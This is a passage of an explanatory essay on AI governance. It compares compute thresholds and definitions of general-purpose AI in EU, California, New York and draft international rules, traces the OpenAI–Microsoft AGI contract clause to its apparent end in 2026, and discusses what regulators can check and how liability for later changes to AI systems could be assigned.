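This is a capability definition with a condition about autonomy. It classifies many familiar products sensibly, but autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add later. A developer could release a broad, highly skilled model that only answers questions, and a customer could put it in a harness, ordinary software that lets it plan, use tools and run for days. The model would then have all three properties without further training. To enforce the definition, a regulator would have to control harnesses as well as models, and even a small team can write a harness.

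A 2025 draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance researchers draws the line by training computation rather than by autonomy or breadth. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23, with possible exceptions for fields such as self-driving cars and medicine. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would otherwise let developers build more capable models every year without exceeding the limits.

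The table applies these lines to four invented models, on the assumption that each run of 2 × 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million.

| Model and training computation | EU general-purpose model | California frontier model | New York bill of June 2025 | Draft international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 5 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No | Below the ban |
| Language model, 6 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | Banned |
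| Language model, 2 × 10^26 | Yes, presumed systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Weather model, 2 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes | Banned unless exempt |

The weather model falls outside the EU and California rules because it is narrow. The New York bill and the draft agreement would cover it because it is large, and under the draft it would need an exception. Officials would then have to decide which large models are narrow enough to be safe, a judgment that the limit on computation was meant to avoid.

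Narrow AI can also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI that can attack power grids and might arrive before general AI. A model that could only design dangerous viruses would be just as worrying, and it might need far less than 10^24 operations. A ban on general AI would cover neither system. Supporters of a ban can reply that they are worried about a different danger, a system that people can no longer control, and that governments can regulate weapons separately. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that the distinction between narrow and general AI can't also be used to separate safe systems from dangerous ones.

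Enforcement is the other common objection. A government could hide its chips or split a training run between several sites, although large runs are still easier to find than most software projects because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Every country with enough chips would also have to accept inspection. A lower limit means more places to inspect, because more organisations can afford to reach it, so the objection is strongest against the draft agreement, whose limit is a hundredth of California's threshold.

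### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if AGI had been declared to exist. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) traces what happened next through the companies' announcements and press reports.

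OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but two companies with opposed interests could argue about that wording for years. A 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information reported this definition, based on documents given to investors.

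This definition is far more concrete than the charter's, although "able to generate" still requires a forecast, not just a look at the accounts. It is also a poor definition of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues' iPhone objection fails against the charter but holds here, because a narrow system that discovered a few very profitable drugs could meet the test. A system that could do every office job might fail it if competitors sold the same thing cheaply. The clause makes more sense as a commercial bargain in which Microsoft kept its rights until the early investors could expect their full return.

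In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft had agreed to have an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models made after AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies had published no definition, no criteria and no names for the panel. An independent panel can stop one party from deciding in its own favour, but it still needs a definition of AGI to apply.

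A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause is dead. The companies haven't published the contract, so this is an inference, but it fits the terms they announced.

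When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that the age of AGI had begun, its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether that was true, because the two companies had replaced a definition of AGI that neither could easily apply with dates and a sum of money.

### What a regulator can check, and when

Legislators can't always use a fixed date, because it doesn't indicate a model's risks. The closest substitute is the amount of computation used in training. A company can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran, without the two having to agree on what intelligence is. Breadth takes longer to establish because testers need a finished model, but they can still measure it before anyone buys the product.

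Nobody can check in advance who will adapt a system, because the adapting happens after release, in thousands of offices, and much of it leaves no trace outside the company. The retailer in CERRE's example changed its shortlist through a settings page. A regulator classifying that system by how much human adaptation it needed would have to obtain the retailer's records, if any exist, and then decide whether choosing a new cut-off score was adaptation or ordinary use.

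Measuring computation doesn't help much, though, after something has gone wrong. If a patient in CERRE's hospital receives too much anaesthetic, the number of operations behind each program won't show whose change led to the error. Investigators need to know who altered the risk scores, when, and whether that vendor told the others. It makes sense to use computation and breadth to decide which companies must register and test their models, and to require records of later changes so that courts can assign responsibility. The EU's rules already do some of both, but the one-third rule captures only changes that use a lot of computation.

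Records also create an incentive to let AI systems adapt themselves. If a company takes on legal duties whenever its staff give a system a new purpose, it can avoid some of those duties by letting the system find its own way of doing the job. The simplest remedy is to hold someone responsible for the changes a system makes to itself, either the developer who gave it that ability or the company that switched it on.
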